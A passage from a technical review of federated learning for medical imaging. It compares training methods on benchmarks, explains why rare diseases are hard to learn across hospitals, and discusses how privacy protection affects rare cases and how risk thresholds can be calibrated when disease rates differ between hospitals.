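| Eyelid glands, infrared | 2 | 76.1 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 74.1 |
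| Bowel polyps, endoscopy | 5 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| Pancreas, MRI | 5 | 47.5 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Right heart chamber, MRI | 5 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 82.5 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 9 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

No method was best overall. FedBN had the highest average score on three tasks (retinal vessels, eyelid glands and the heart chamber). FedRDN led on two and practically tied for first on brain tumours. Three other methods led on one task each. One of these, FedLWS, adjusts the averaged model layer by layer. It was best on the prostate with 84.9 but scored 56.8 on the pancreas, four points below FedAvg.

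Zhu and colleagues rate FedBN the most robust method, and their results broadly support this. FedBN did worse than single-site training on only two of the nine tasks, compared with four for FedAvg. Its largest gain over FedAvg, 7.6 points, came on the breast-cancer slides, where the sites are three slide scanners with 60 images each. This is the benchmark's clearest case of feature shift, which FedBN's local normalisation ought to help with. However, each scanner had only about 12 test images, and scores varied by several points between training runs. On the ultrasound, pancreas and brain-tumour tasks, FedBN was no better than FedAvg.

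The results on the slides also confirm that FedNova has no advantage over FedAvg when sites take equal numbers of steps. The three sites did so because they had equal numbers of images, and the two methods' scores matched to the second decimal place.

Results for individual hospitals varied much more than these averages. The fifth polyp site, with 196 of the 1,448 images, scored 71.6 with its own model and 49.7 with FedAvg. FedRDN raised this to 65.9 and Ditto to 68.1, but none of the 13 methods matched the site's own model. The first polyp site, with 60 images, scored 72.8 with its own model and 90.0 with FedAvg. The sixth prostate site scored 62.3 with its own model and 78.5 with FedAvg, but it had only 12 patients, which left two or three for testing. A federation that picks its method by the overall average could easily choose one that leaves a member worse off than training alone.

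The benchmark is a weak test of FedProx because the penalty seems to have had very little effect. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.001 on every task, and FedProx scored within 0.6 points of FedAvg on eight of the nine. In the two-hospital example, a penalty of 0.001 would move the result from 0.5 to 0.5002, although the comparison is loose because parameters of a real network have different curvatures. Ditto used the same value and averaged 45.9 on the pancreas, close to single-site training and 15 points below FedAvg, so a stronger pull towards the shared model might have helped there.

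Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of rounds while keeping total local training fixed. On the eyelid glands, nearly all the shared-model methods did better with more frequent averaging, as client drift predicts. On the prostate and ultrasound tasks, FedAvg and FedProx did better with less frequent averaging, which drift alone cannot explain. FedBN's score on polyps fell from 80.8 with 400 rounds to 76.2 with 50, so longer local training between rounds can also hurt FedBN.

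### When FedAvg is good enough

*Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions* (Lee, Gong and colleagues, presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2025) came to a more conservative conclusion. The study compared FedAvg with seven newer methods on images of blood cells and skin lesions, trying three values of each newer method's main setting. The table gives the accuracy on skin lesions with non-IID data for FedAvg and four of the newer methods.

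| Method | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.9% | (nothing to tune) |
| FedProx | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| FedSAM | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| FedGAMMA | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| FedCM | 73.9% | 25.7% |

FedSAM and FedGAMMA search for solutions where small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss, and FedCM adds the direction of earlier updates to local training. The best alternative to FedAvg was less than half a point more accurate, even though Lee and colleagues chose the settings using the same accuracy figures they report, which favours the alternatives. A bad setting lowered accuracy by eight points or more. Label skew lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 81.6% to 77.9%, and the best alternative made up only about an eighth of that drop.

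FedProx did badly at its strongest penalty, 0.1. A strong penalty slows training, so FedProx may have needed more rounds. FedDyn, another method in the comparison, scored 73.52% at all three settings, which suggests that changing the setting had no effect in this implementation.

These results apply to a federation quite unlike a group of hospitals. Lee and colleagues divided each dataset among 100 simulated sites, ten of which took part in each round. They used the Dirichlet method with α = 1, which gives fairly mild label skew. All the sites drew on the same collection, so scanners did not differ systematically between them. The main network was a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately, so it avoids the problem that FedBN was designed to solve. They did not test FedBN, SCAFFOLD or FedNova. The study is good evidence that mild label skew is not a reason to replace FedAvg,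 but it does not conflict with FedBN's results on slides from different scanners.

FedProx does better in other comparisons. Chhetri and colleagues tested six methods in 16 settings and found FedProx best in seven, mainly with non-IID data, while FedAvg and SCAFFOLD did best mainly with IID data. In the heart-disease simulation, FedProx reached 85.0% accuracy, FedNova 84.5% and SCAFFOLD 84.2%. The simulation paper therefore calls FedProx the state of the art, but differences of less than one point in one small simulation cannot support that claim.

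*Federated Learning for Breast Cancer Classification* (Lachemi, Merati and Mahmoudi, 2026) compared training methods on mammograms from several public collections. FedAvg was the most accurate method when the data were balanced, and also when one of the five simulated hospitals had no malignant cases, where it reached 99.2% accuracy. FedProx did best under the most extreme differences, with 98.5%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 97.9% of the images at the largest simulated hospital in the most skewed set-ups were benign, so a model that called every image benign would score 97.9% there.

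Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, tested 20 methods on 22 datasets, each divided among five simulated sites. The same degree of label skew reduced accuracy much more in some tasks than in others. At α = 0.5, the methods' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 51.5% for Alzheimer's disease and from 59.4% to 38.6% for knee X-rays, but only from 80.6% to 79.6% for recognising abdominal organs.

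The ranking of the methods changed just as much. FedGH, which shares features and a common final layer, reached 79.3% on diabetic eye disease with label skew, almost ten points above average. On colon tissue it scored 68.0%, about 18 points below average. Some of these differences probably have little to do with the methods. On blood cells, FedProx scored 98.4% and FedAvg 82.4% with IID data, but with label skew they scored 79.6% and 79.8%. FedProx's penalty is meant to prevent drift, and there should have been little drift with IID data, so chance or the early-stopping rule is a more likely explanation for the gap.

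Mao and colleagues also measured training time. On skin lesions, FedAvg took 0.96 hours, FedProx 0.95 and FedBN 1.05, while the slowest method, FedNP, took 3.61. They ran everything on one server, so these times exclude the network delays of a real federation. In practice, tuning may add more time than the choice of method. Trying three penalties at two learning rates requires six complete training runs, each at the pace of the slowest hospital.

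### Changing the weights and choosing which sites train

A server can also change how much weight each site's model gets without altering local training. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition built around this approach. Teams trained a model to outline brain tumours in a simulated federation of 23 sites. They could change how the server combined the models and which sites trained in each round, but not the network or the local training. The score rewarded both accurate outlines and fast training.

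Six of the seven teams in 2022 calculated several weights for each site and combined them. One weight was usually based on the site's number of cases, as in FedAvg. Others reflected how much the site's loss had recently fallen, or how close its parameters were to the average. Suppose three hospitals have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by size and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by a second measure. Averaging the two gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Multiplying them and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. Teams that multiplied their weights tended to rank higher.

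Five teams also left some sites out of some rounds. In the simulation, sites with many cases took the longest, so leaving them out shortened a round but lost a lot of training. The winning team instead used the six largest sites. The runner-up alternated between rounds with every site and rounds without the slow ones. Teams that selected sites reported faster training with no loss of accuracy, and sometimes a gain. Zenk and colleagues suggest that random selection may give small sites more influence, because the large ones do not outweigh them in every round.

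Some teams found in their own experiments that adaptive weights could beat FedAvg, but the experiments differed so much that no method stood out. FL-MedSegBench, which includes brain scans from the same challenge, found no benefit from adaptive averaging. FedAvg scored 85.6 there, and the adaptive methods FedAWA and FedLWS both scored 85.4.

A method that scores well in the challenge may not be the right choice for hospitals. Training only at the six largest sites leaves out the cases from the other 17, which may include diseases that the large sites rarely see. Giving more weight to updates close to the average protects the model from a faulty update, but it also reduces the influence of a hospital whose patients really are different.

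### Pretrained and foundation models

Most of the methods above are several years old, and many projects now start from a model already trained on a large collection of images, such as a foundation model, which is a large model meant to be adapted to many tasks. This should reduce drift, because training starts closer to a good solution and the sites need fewer steps. The hospitals can also freeze most of the network and train only a small part, which leaves fewer parameters that can drift apart. If that part is a single linear layer with a penalty on large weights, the loss is bowl-shaped and the convergence guarantees for FedAvg apply.

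The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. *Federated Foundation Model for GI Endoscopy Images* (2025) pretrained a model across simulated sites and then adapted it to several tasks. Models without pretraining were among the worst on every task. Federated pretraining with averaging came closest to the study's upper bound, whether the sites' images were similar or different. These results show that pretraining improves the final model and that sites can do it together, but not that a pretrained model makes later federated training less sensitive to differences between hospitals.

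A model pretrained on general images may also miss details that matter in medicine. *Federated CLIP for Resource-Efficient Heterogeneous Medical Image Classification* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match ordinary pictures with captions. CLIP stays frozen, and the sites train and exchange only a small adapter, which greatly reduces the traffic. The paper cites earlier work in which CLIP's sensitivity for skin cancer was only about 50%. If a frozen network's output lacks the details that separate two diagnoses, an adapter that works only on that output cannot recover them.

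Starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee good results with FedAvg. Zhao and colleagues' pretrained network lost accuracy under FedAvg, and the pancreatic-cancer study in which FedAvg did slightly worse than guessing also used foundation models. Label skew can still bias the final layer even if all the earlier layers are frozen and perfect.

*FM$^2$* (2026) argues that ordinary personalised methods are insufficient when hospitals contribute different kinds of images, such as CT scans at one site and microscope slides at another, because these methods were designed only for label skew. FedBN is an exception because it was designed for feature shift, but keeping a few normalisation layers local seems unlikely to help much when the images have almost nothing in common. *FM$^2$* proposes a foundation model for such mixtures and reports better results than existing methods on its own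 benchmark of five image types.

### Matching the method to the difference

A survey of the hospitals' data can guide the initial choice of training method. The table lists what to try first after FedAvg and single-site models have provided a baseline.

| What differs between hospitals | First method to try | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of cases | FedAvg | Large hospitals dominate the average |
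| Number of local steps per round | Equal steps everywhere, or FedNova | Corrects no other kind of drift |
| How common each diagnosis is | FedAvg with shorter local training and a falling learning rate, then FedProx | More rounds, and a full training run for each penalty |
| Scanners, stains or protocols | Harmonised images, then FedBN if the network uses batch normalisation | A new hospital has no normalisation layers of its own |
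| Scanners, but everyone must use one model | FedRDN or group normalisation | May fit each hospital less well than a personalised model |
| The meaning of a label | A common definition or, failing that, local last layers or fine-tuning | Each hospital needs enough labelled cases |
| One hospital does worse than with its own model | Fine-tuning or Ditto for that hospital | Its own model may still be better |
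| The kind of image | A separate federation for each kind | Fewer cases in each federation |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Kurian and colleagues support the first directly, though only in simulation. The advice on scanners has the broadest support, from FL-MedSegBench. The advice on labels rests mostly on the reasoning that one model cannot give two answers to the same image. It is unclear when harmonising images is enough and when the model itself should differ between hospitals. *When To Adapt?* (2026) compares the two approaches on six imaging tasks and examines how the kind and size of the shift affect each. If the main worry is a rare diagnosis, the hospitals may also need to reweight their cases.

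Personalisation leaves a hospital outside the federation with no obvious version of the model to use. Fine-tuning and Ditto keep a shared model, which the new hospital can start with. With FedPer, the new hospital gets no last layers and needs labelled cases of its own to train them. With FedBN, it can measure the means and variances on its own unlabelled scans, but it would have to take the normalisation layers' learned scales and offsets from another hospital or average them across several. Zhu and colleagues tested only shared-model methods on datasets from outside the federation, so their benchmark, though it provides the strongest evidence for FedBN, does not show how well FedBN would work at a new hospital.

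## Learning rare diseases when each hospital has few cases or none

None of these training methods adds patients, and the number of patients is the first limit on learning a rare disease. Suppose 20 hospitals have 5,000 scans each and a finding appears in 1 scan in 10,000. The federation has 100,000 scans but only about 10 cases, an average of 0.5 per hospital. If the cases fall at random, the number at each hospital follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a hospital has none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

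| Cases at a hospital | Probability | Expected number of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12 |
| One | 30% | 6 |
| Two or more | 9% | 2 |

Twelve hospitals cannot train their own model for this finding, and six have a single case, which they can use for training or testing but not both. If every hospital sets aside a random fifth of its scans for testing, the federation has about eight cases for training and two for testing, with an 11% chance of no test cases. One pass through the 80,000 training scans in batches of 50 takes 1,600 steps, and only about eight of those steps include a case.

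With two test cases, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if the model finds both, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. Cross-validation helps a little, because it trains several models and tests on every case once. But finding 8 of 10 cases still gives an interval from 44% to 97%. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, the hospitals would need about 60 test cases, or 600,000 scans.

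Overall accuracy is no use here, since a model that never reports the finding is right on 99.99% of scans. Among 100,000 patients, even a model with 99% specificity would flag about 1,000 without the finding and at most 10 with it. The useful figures are the sensitivity for the rare disease, the precision (the share of flagged patients who have it) and the number of cases behind each.

Researchers often summarise sensitivity with balanced accuracy, which averages it over all diagnoses so that each counts equally. *FedRare* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. The two rarest make up 2.6% of the images, so missing every case of both would lower a model's accuracy by at most 2.6 points but its balanced accuracy by up to 29 points. Balanced accuracy can still be as high as 86% when a model misses every case of one of the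 seven diagnoses.

### How local training erases an absent disease

The softmax function turns the final layer's scores, z(c) for each diagnosis c, into probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(j),

where the sum runs over all diagnoses j. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p(y) for a patient whose correct diagnosis is y. Its slope is p(y) − 1 for the correct diagnosis's score and p(c) for every other score. Training moves each score against its slope, so every patient raises the score of the correct diagnosis and lowers all the others.

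Suppose the model gives a healthy patient a 70% probability of no disease, 20% of a common disease and 10% of a rare one. The slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a training step lowers the rare disease's score. Training on a patient with the common disease lowers it too. At a hospital with no cases of the rare disease, the score therefore keeps falling, though more slowly as the probability approaches zero.

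Patients without the disease also lower its score in pooled training, but there the rare cases raise it. One rare patient given a 10% probability has a slope of −0.9, nine times the magnitude of the healthy patient's slope. The score settles where the two effects balance. In the federation of 20 hospitals, 12 have no rare cases to raise the score during training, so it can't recover there until the server next averages the models.

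The damage also affects patients at other hospitals. The rare disease's score is a weighted sum of the features that the network extracts from a scan, and each local step subtracts a small multiple of the current patient's features from those weights. In many networks the features cannot be negative, so the subtraction lowers the score of every patient who shares any of those features, including patients who have the disease.

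Weighting hospitals by size can make this worse. Imagine that a specialist clinic has 1,000 scans, including all ten cases, and 19 general hospitals have 5,000 scans each and no cases. The clinic's weight is 1,000/96,000, about 1%. If local training raises the rare disease's score by 2 at the clinic and lowers it by 0.1 at each general hospital, the average changes by

0.0104 × 2 − 0.9896 × 0.1 ≈ −0.08.

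The shared model gets worse at recognising the disease, although the clinic's own model improved. With equal weights, the change would be 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 0.1 = +0.005, just enough to stop the decline. But each of the clinic's patients, with or without the disease, would then count five times as much as a patient elsewhere.

### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy is a class-balanced loss, which weights each case in inverse proportion to how common its diagnosis is. With 10 cases among 100,000 scans, each case would count about 10,000 times as much as a scan without the finding. One scan wrongly labelled as a case would then outweigh thousands of scans correctly labelled as negative.

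Focal loss gives more weight to difficult scans instead. It multiplies the loss by (1 − p(y))^γ, where p(y) is the model's predicted probability for the labelled diagnosis. With γ = 2, a scan with p(y) = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one with p(y) = 0.1 keeps 81%. This reduces the total effect of thousands of easy, healthy scans on training. It also emphasises mislabelled scans, which look difficult because their labels are wrong. Neither loss can raise a disease's score at a hospital with no cases to reweight.

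Logit adjustment builds the frequency of each diagnosis into training. *FedLTLib* (Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a version that replaces z(c), the network's score for diagnosis c, with z(c) + τ ln π(c) during training, where π(c) is the frequency of the diagnosis and τ sets the strength of the correction. The added term accounts for how rare a disease is, so training does not have to lower z(c) to do so. Suppose the only possible answers are "healthy" and a disease with a frequency of 0.0001, and the network gives them equal scores. With τ = 1, a healthy scan pushes the disease's score down with a slope of 0.0001, compared with 0.5 without the adjustment.

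After training, the network uses its scores without the added term, which amounts to treating all diagnoses as equally common. This raises sensitivity for rare diseases but greatly overstates their probability. To get realistic risks, a hospital has to add the logarithm of its own diagnosis frequencies to the scores. *FedIIC* (2022), the revised version of Wu and colleagues' paper, uses a related method that sets a margin for each diagnosis based on how common it is and how hard it currently is to classify.

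A hospital can also restrict the softmax to the diagnoses it has. In the example with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the first two become 78% and 22%, and the rare disease's score does not change. Logit adjustment with local frequencies does the same, because ln 0 is minus infinity and the absent diagnosis drops out. FedRS, one of the earlier methods Wu and colleagues discuss, also restricts these updates. The hospital doesn't need to send anyone its counts. However, the model no longer learns what the rare finding does not look like from the 60,000 scans at the 12 hospitals without cases, so false alarms could increase there.

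### Sharing or inventing examples

Other methods give every hospital some information about the diseases it lacks. One approach keeps the shared network's feature layers and retrains only the final layer, using equal numbers of examples from each diagnosis. The server has no patient data, so it retrains on artificial feature vectors. In CCVR, each site sends the mean and variance of the features for each diagnosis, and the server samples vectors from these distributions. In CReFF, the server constructs vectors that produce nearly the same gradients as the sites' real cases. A site with a single case of a disease cannot estimate a variance, and the gradient it computes is very unreliable, so both methods are weakest for the rarest diseases.

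FedRare shares prototypes, which are the average features of each diagnosis. Sites with rare cases send their prototypes to the server, which combines them and sends the result to every site. During local training, each site draws its patients' features towards the prototype of the correct diagnosis and away from the others. A site that has never had a vascular lesion can therefore still learn to separate the features of its moles from those of vascular lesions.

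Synthetic images can stand in for the cases a hospital lacks. *Federated Medical Image Classification under Class and Domain Imbalance* (2026) describes a method that trains an image generator on public skin-lesion data, then uses it at the sites to create images of rare conditions and images in the style of less common cameras. Average accuracy was almost 3% better than with the best competing method, but the largest gains were for the uncommon cameras, so the average is weak evidence that the method helps with rare diseases. The method also needs public images of the disease, and a generator trained on a few patients is unlikely to produce the variation found in other patients.

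Augmentation, which rotates or otherwise alters existing images, has the same limitation. Ghanta combined it with FedProx and reached 87.2% accuracy on brain tumours with strong label skew. But every simulated hospital had at least 100 training images of each class, so the experiment did not test hospitals with no cases of a disease.

### Results on skin lesions

The FedRare experiment did test this. Wu and colleagues divided HAM10000 among ten simulated sites of about 700 images each. Four sites had 29 images of dermatofibroma and 41 of vascular lesions between them, and the other six had none of either. (The paper's data table lists six sites without rare cases, but its abstract gives four.) The table shows the average sensitivity for the common and the rare diagnoses, and the average precision for the rare ones.

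| Training | Sensitivity, five common diagnoses | Sensitivity, two rare diagnoses | Precision, two rare diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site | 68.1% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| FedAvg | 80.1% | 56.3% | 84.8% |
| FedProx | 79.7% | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| FedRare | 82.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Pooled | 82.8% | 78.2% | 67.6% |

FedAvg raised sensitivity for the common diagnoses by 12 points. For the two rare ones, its sensitivity was no higher than the average for single-site models at the four sites with rare cases. The other six sites still benefited, because models trained only on their own data could not detect either disease.

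FedAvg's model seldom predicted a rare diagnosis but, as the precision column shows, was usually right when it did. This suggests that training at the six sites had pushed the scores for rare diagnoses too low. Lowering the threshold for these diagnoses might have recovered some of the missed cases without retraining. Wu and colleagues did not report AUC for each diagnosis, which would have shown how much a new threshold could achieve.

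Most of FedRare's improvement came from the prototypes. Adding them to FedAvg raised sensitivity for the rare diagnoses from 56.3% to 69.1%, while changes made only within each site, including repeated sampling of rare cases, raised it to just 58.6%. Training on pooled images was still 10 points better than the full method, so the prototypes do not replace the images.

The validation set had only about 77 images of the rare diagnoses, so FedRare's 12-point gain over FedAvg corresponds to about nine images. On a separate official test set, balanced accuracy was 79.7% for FedRare and 70.1% for FedAvg. The researchers compared several settings on that test set, which favours their method, but even the worst setting they reported scored 76.4%.

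### Retinal scans and a disagreement between benchmarks

In *GTAFL*, Chen, Zeng and Jiang (2026) examined how models perform when the mix of diagnoses changes after training. They divided retinal scans from four diagnostic categories among 20 simulated sites, with 50 times as many training images in the most common category as in the rarest. They then tested the models on scans with the same mix as in training, with equal numbers from each category, and with the order of frequency reversed. The first row of the table gives calculated results for a model that always names the most common category.

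| Model | Same mix | Equal numbers | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest category | 73% | 25% | 1.5% |
| FedAvg | 73.8% | 25.2% | 5.3% |
| CReFF | 38.5% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| GTAFL | 72.7% | 58.9% | 74.4% |

FedAvg's model reached 73.8% accuracy but had learned little more than to predict the most common category. GTAFL trains three final layers, one for each mix of categories, and combines their predictions by voting. It did much better than FedAvg when the rare categories became common and scored only one point lower when they stayed rare.

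The comparison is not quite even because GTAFL also refines its feature layers on the unlabeled test images, and the other methods do not. Chen and colleagues tested removing this step only on ordinary photographs, where accuracy on the reversed mix fell from 78.1% to 71.5%, slightly below CReFF's 72.3%.

FedAvg's result may also be unusually bad. On the same collection of photographs, with equal numbers in the test, FedAvg reached 15.8% in this study and 72.2% in Lin and Wang's benchmark, although both used the same imbalance and degree of label skew. Differences in the network or the learning rate may explain the gap. Either way, rarity alone cannot explain FedAvg's near-total failure on the retinal scans.

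Lin and Wang compared 13 methods on photographs. The table gives accuracy on their most imbalanced set of 100 classes, where the most common class had 500 training images and the rarest had five. Overall accuracy counts every class equally.

| Method | Main idea | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Plain averaging | 61.2% | 28.2% | 6.1% | 40.6% |
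| FedProx | Penalty on drift | 58.5% | 26.1% | 4.2% | 37.9% |
| FedLC | Adjusted scores | 60.7% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 40.3% |
| CReFF | Retrained final layer | 47.6% | 27.7% | 10.1% | 34.1% |
| CCVR | Retrained final layer | 61.7% | 32.9% | 10.8% | 42.9% |
| FedIC | Distillation | 35.2% | 34.0% | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| FedYoYo | Distillation and adjusted scores | 67.5% | 45.7% | 26.4% | 52.8% |

In distillation, a model learns from another model's predictions as well as from labels. FedYoYo instead uses the model's own prediction for a lightly altered image as a target for a heavily altered version of the same image. FedYoYo had the best accuracy on rare classes and improved on FedAvg in all three groups, but it still misclassified almost three quarters of the images from rare classes.

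FedIC had the lowest overall accuracy in the table but was nearly four times as accurate as FedAvg on rare classes. A hospital might still reject it, because most patients have common conditions and FedIC's accuracy on those was 26 percentage points lower. FedProx did worse than FedAvg on rare classes, so limiting drift does not by itself correct an imbalance between diagnoses.

Tests on photographs of animals and vehicles cannot show which method is best for scans. But CReFF scored far above FedAvg in one study and below it in the other, which is a good reason to compare any of these methods with a well-tuned FedAvg and report the results for each diagnosis.

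### Why privacy protection is hardest on rare cases

Several of these remedies require hospitals to reveal something about their rare patients. In GTAFL, each participating site sends the server its count for every diagnosis in every round. If a hospital's count for a disease rises from zero to one, anyone with access to the server's data can tell that the hospital has a new patient with that disease. A prototype calculated from one patient is that patient's own features rather than an average.

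Logit adjustment can use disease frequencies for the whole federation, so the server needs only the total counts, which secure aggregation can provide. With just two hospitals, however, each could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. Even if the counts are secret, a server that sees each hospital's update can sometimes detect that a hospital has cases of a disease. At a hospital without the disease, ordinary training can only lower the constant term in that disease's score, so an increase means the hospital has at least one case.

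Differential privacy offers a formal limit on what a model can reveal. A randomised training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, including one patient's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, ignoring δ. For a group of ten patients, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. A model can therefore learn from ten cases under this guarantee, but very little from one.

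The usual training method shortens, or "clips", each patient's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length C, then adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping alone can bias the model against a rare disease. For example, a model with only a constant term, trained on the 100,000 scans that include 10 cases, should predict a frequency of 0.0001. At that prediction, each case pushes the term up by almost 1 and each other scan pushes it down by 0.0001, so the pushes cancel out. With C = 0.1, each case pushes the term up by only 0.1, while the other scans' gradients are too small to be clipped. The pushes then cancel out at a predicted frequency of about 0.00001, a tenth of the correct value.

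The noise then obscures what remains. If its standard deviation equals C, the noise in each parameter is as large as the most one patient can contribute across all parameters in that step. Many patients with a common disease change the model in the same direction, so their combined contribution stands out from the noise, but a rare disease may have only one patient in the batch.

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) tested training with privacy protection on 193,311 chest X-rays gathered in one place. The private model kept 97% of the ordinary model's AUC and largely did not worsen discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses. However, they found signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and subgroups. They had first trained the model without privacy protection on about 210,000 other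 chest X-rays, which probably helped a great deal.

A larger comparison of starting points, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026), supports that explanation. It used five X-ray datasets. On the smallest, which had 12,000 training images, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs fell from an AUC of 0.885 to 0.594 when ε was at most 1, while a model pretrained on chest X-rays fell only from 0.943 to 0.905. For a rare disease, this favours learning general features from other scans first and using the limited privacy budget on the few cases. However, the study compared small and large datasets, not rare and common diseases.

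Federated studies give more direct figures, though for groups that are not very rare. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a federated heart-risk model in a study where about 17% of patients were at high risk. The model's sensitivity for these patients was 78% with ε at about 13.4 and 65% with ε at about 6.6. The server carries part of each earlier update into the next one, so random noise partly cancels over the rounds while a consistent signal from the high-risk patients builds up.

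An average can also hide this kind of loss. In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), strengthening privacy from none to ε = 0.05 raised the disparity between groups within sites from 0.019 to 0.076, while average accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%. Neither study tested anything as rare as a disease with one case per hospital, where the loss could be much greater.

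### Federations built around a rare disease

Despite these problems, federated learning may be the only practical way to assemble enough cases. In the federation of 20 hospitals, the expected number of cases rises from 0.5 at a single hospital to 10 across all of them. Recruiting specialist centres is far more efficient than adding general hospitals, since a centre that receives referrals may see more cases than dozens of general hospitals together. A federation of 71 sites studied glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, by combining cases scattered across them.

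Federated learning can help even with only two institutions if their patients differ. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* describes a model for collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare muscle diseases, that the US National Institutes of Health and University College London trained with FedAvg. The model sorts images by the genetic mechanism behind the disease, and the design assumes that each institution can supply examples of mechanisms that are too rare in the other's data. The task suits federated learning well, but the evidence is still limited. The 2025 preprint has only a handful of test images for each mechanism, so one different prediction would change the sensitivity for that mechanism considerably.

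*FHBF* (Pezoulas, Kalatzis and colleagues, 2024) used more patients, drawn from European databases on primary Sjögren's syndrome, a rare autoimmune disease. The goal was to identify patients with lymphoma, which affects about 5% of them. The model was a collection of decision trees that was updated on each database in turn. In one test, the new method had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 73%, while a standard method had a sensitivity of 63%. The sensitivities in that test are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 lymphoma patients and that the methods found 15 and 10 of them. If 5% of patients have lymphoma, only about one in six patients flagged by the new method would have it.

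The researchers excluded databases with no reported lymphoma. This prevents those databases from erasing what the model has learned, but it also discards their patients' data and makes lymphoma look more common than it is. Hospitals should first find out why a count is zero. Among 200 patients who each have a 5% risk, about ten should have lymphoma, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 28,000. A zero from such a database more likely means that nobody recorded the diagnosis, and training on its patients as if they were free of lymphoma would give the model wrong labels.

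## Borderline diagnoses and hospitals that draw the line differently

A federation can have thousands of examples of a disease and still handle its borderline cases badly. The same findings can mean a higher risk at a hospital where the disease is more common. Doctors at different hospitals can also give similar patients different diagnoses. Changing one number in the model can correct for a difference in how common the disease is, but resolving a disagreement between doctors requires a medical decision.

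### The same findings on opposite sides of a threshold

In the ventilator study, 18% of pressure reductions lasted in the Bern database and 46% in the Boston one. Suppose two hospitals have these rates of positive outcomes, and a patient at each has the same findings. Suppose also that such findings are twice as common among patients with a positive outcome as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, they double the odds at both hospitals:

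18% hospital: 2 × 0.18/0.82 = 0.44, a probability of 30.5%

46% hospital: 2 × 0.46/0.54 = 1.70, a probability of 63%.

A 50% threshold correctly puts the two patients on opposite sides. At the hospital where 18% of patients are positive, a patient reaches 50% only if their findings are at least 4.6 times as common among positive patients as among negative ones. At the hospital where 46% are positive, the findings need to be only 1.2 times as common.

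A shared model that uses only the findings must give both patients the same risk. If the hospitals are equally large, 32% of all patients have a positive outcome, and the best such model gives odds of 2 × 0.32/0.68 = 0.94, or a risk of 48.5%. Both patients fall just below the threshold, although the one at the 46% hospital should be above it. The AUC at each hospital would not show this error.

Each hospital can repair this by adjusting the model's intercept, which adds a constant to every patient's log-odds:

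corrected log-odds = shared log-odds + ln(local odds / training odds).

The odds in brackets are the odds of a positive outcome before anyone looks at the findings. They are 0.22 and 0.85 at the two hospitals and 0.47 in the training data, so the constants are −0.76 and +0.59. Adding these to the shared model's log-odds for these patients, −0.06, gives −0.82 and 0.53, or probabilities of 30.5% and 63%.

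The intercept of a model trained with FedAvg may not match the overall rate, as happened with the screening clinic and the cancer centre, so it is safer for a hospital to fit the constant on its own patients with known outcomes. The right value makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate. With 200 patients and a rate of 18%, the constant has a standard error of at least 0.18, enough to move a 30% risk by about four percentage points.

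The correction assumes that the findings are equally informative at both hospitals. This may not hold at a referral centre, where doctors elsewhere have referred patients because of the same finding that the model uses. Suppose that 60% of positive patients have the finding at both hospitals, while 30% of negative patients have it at an ordinary hospital and 50% at the referral centre. The finding then multiplies the odds by 2 at the ordinary hospital but by only 1.2 at the centre. If 46% of the centre's patients are positive, a patient there with the finding has a 51% risk, not the 63% that the corrected model would predict. The correction adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, so it cannot fix this error. The hospital could detect the problem by comparing predicted and actual risk among patients who have the finding.

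The threshold is a separate choice. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed case is four times as bad, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, and both patients are above it. Hospitals may have good reasons to choose different thresholds, for example because follow-up tests are riskier or harder to get at one of them, but they need accurate risk estimates first.

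### Seven hospitals and one eye disease

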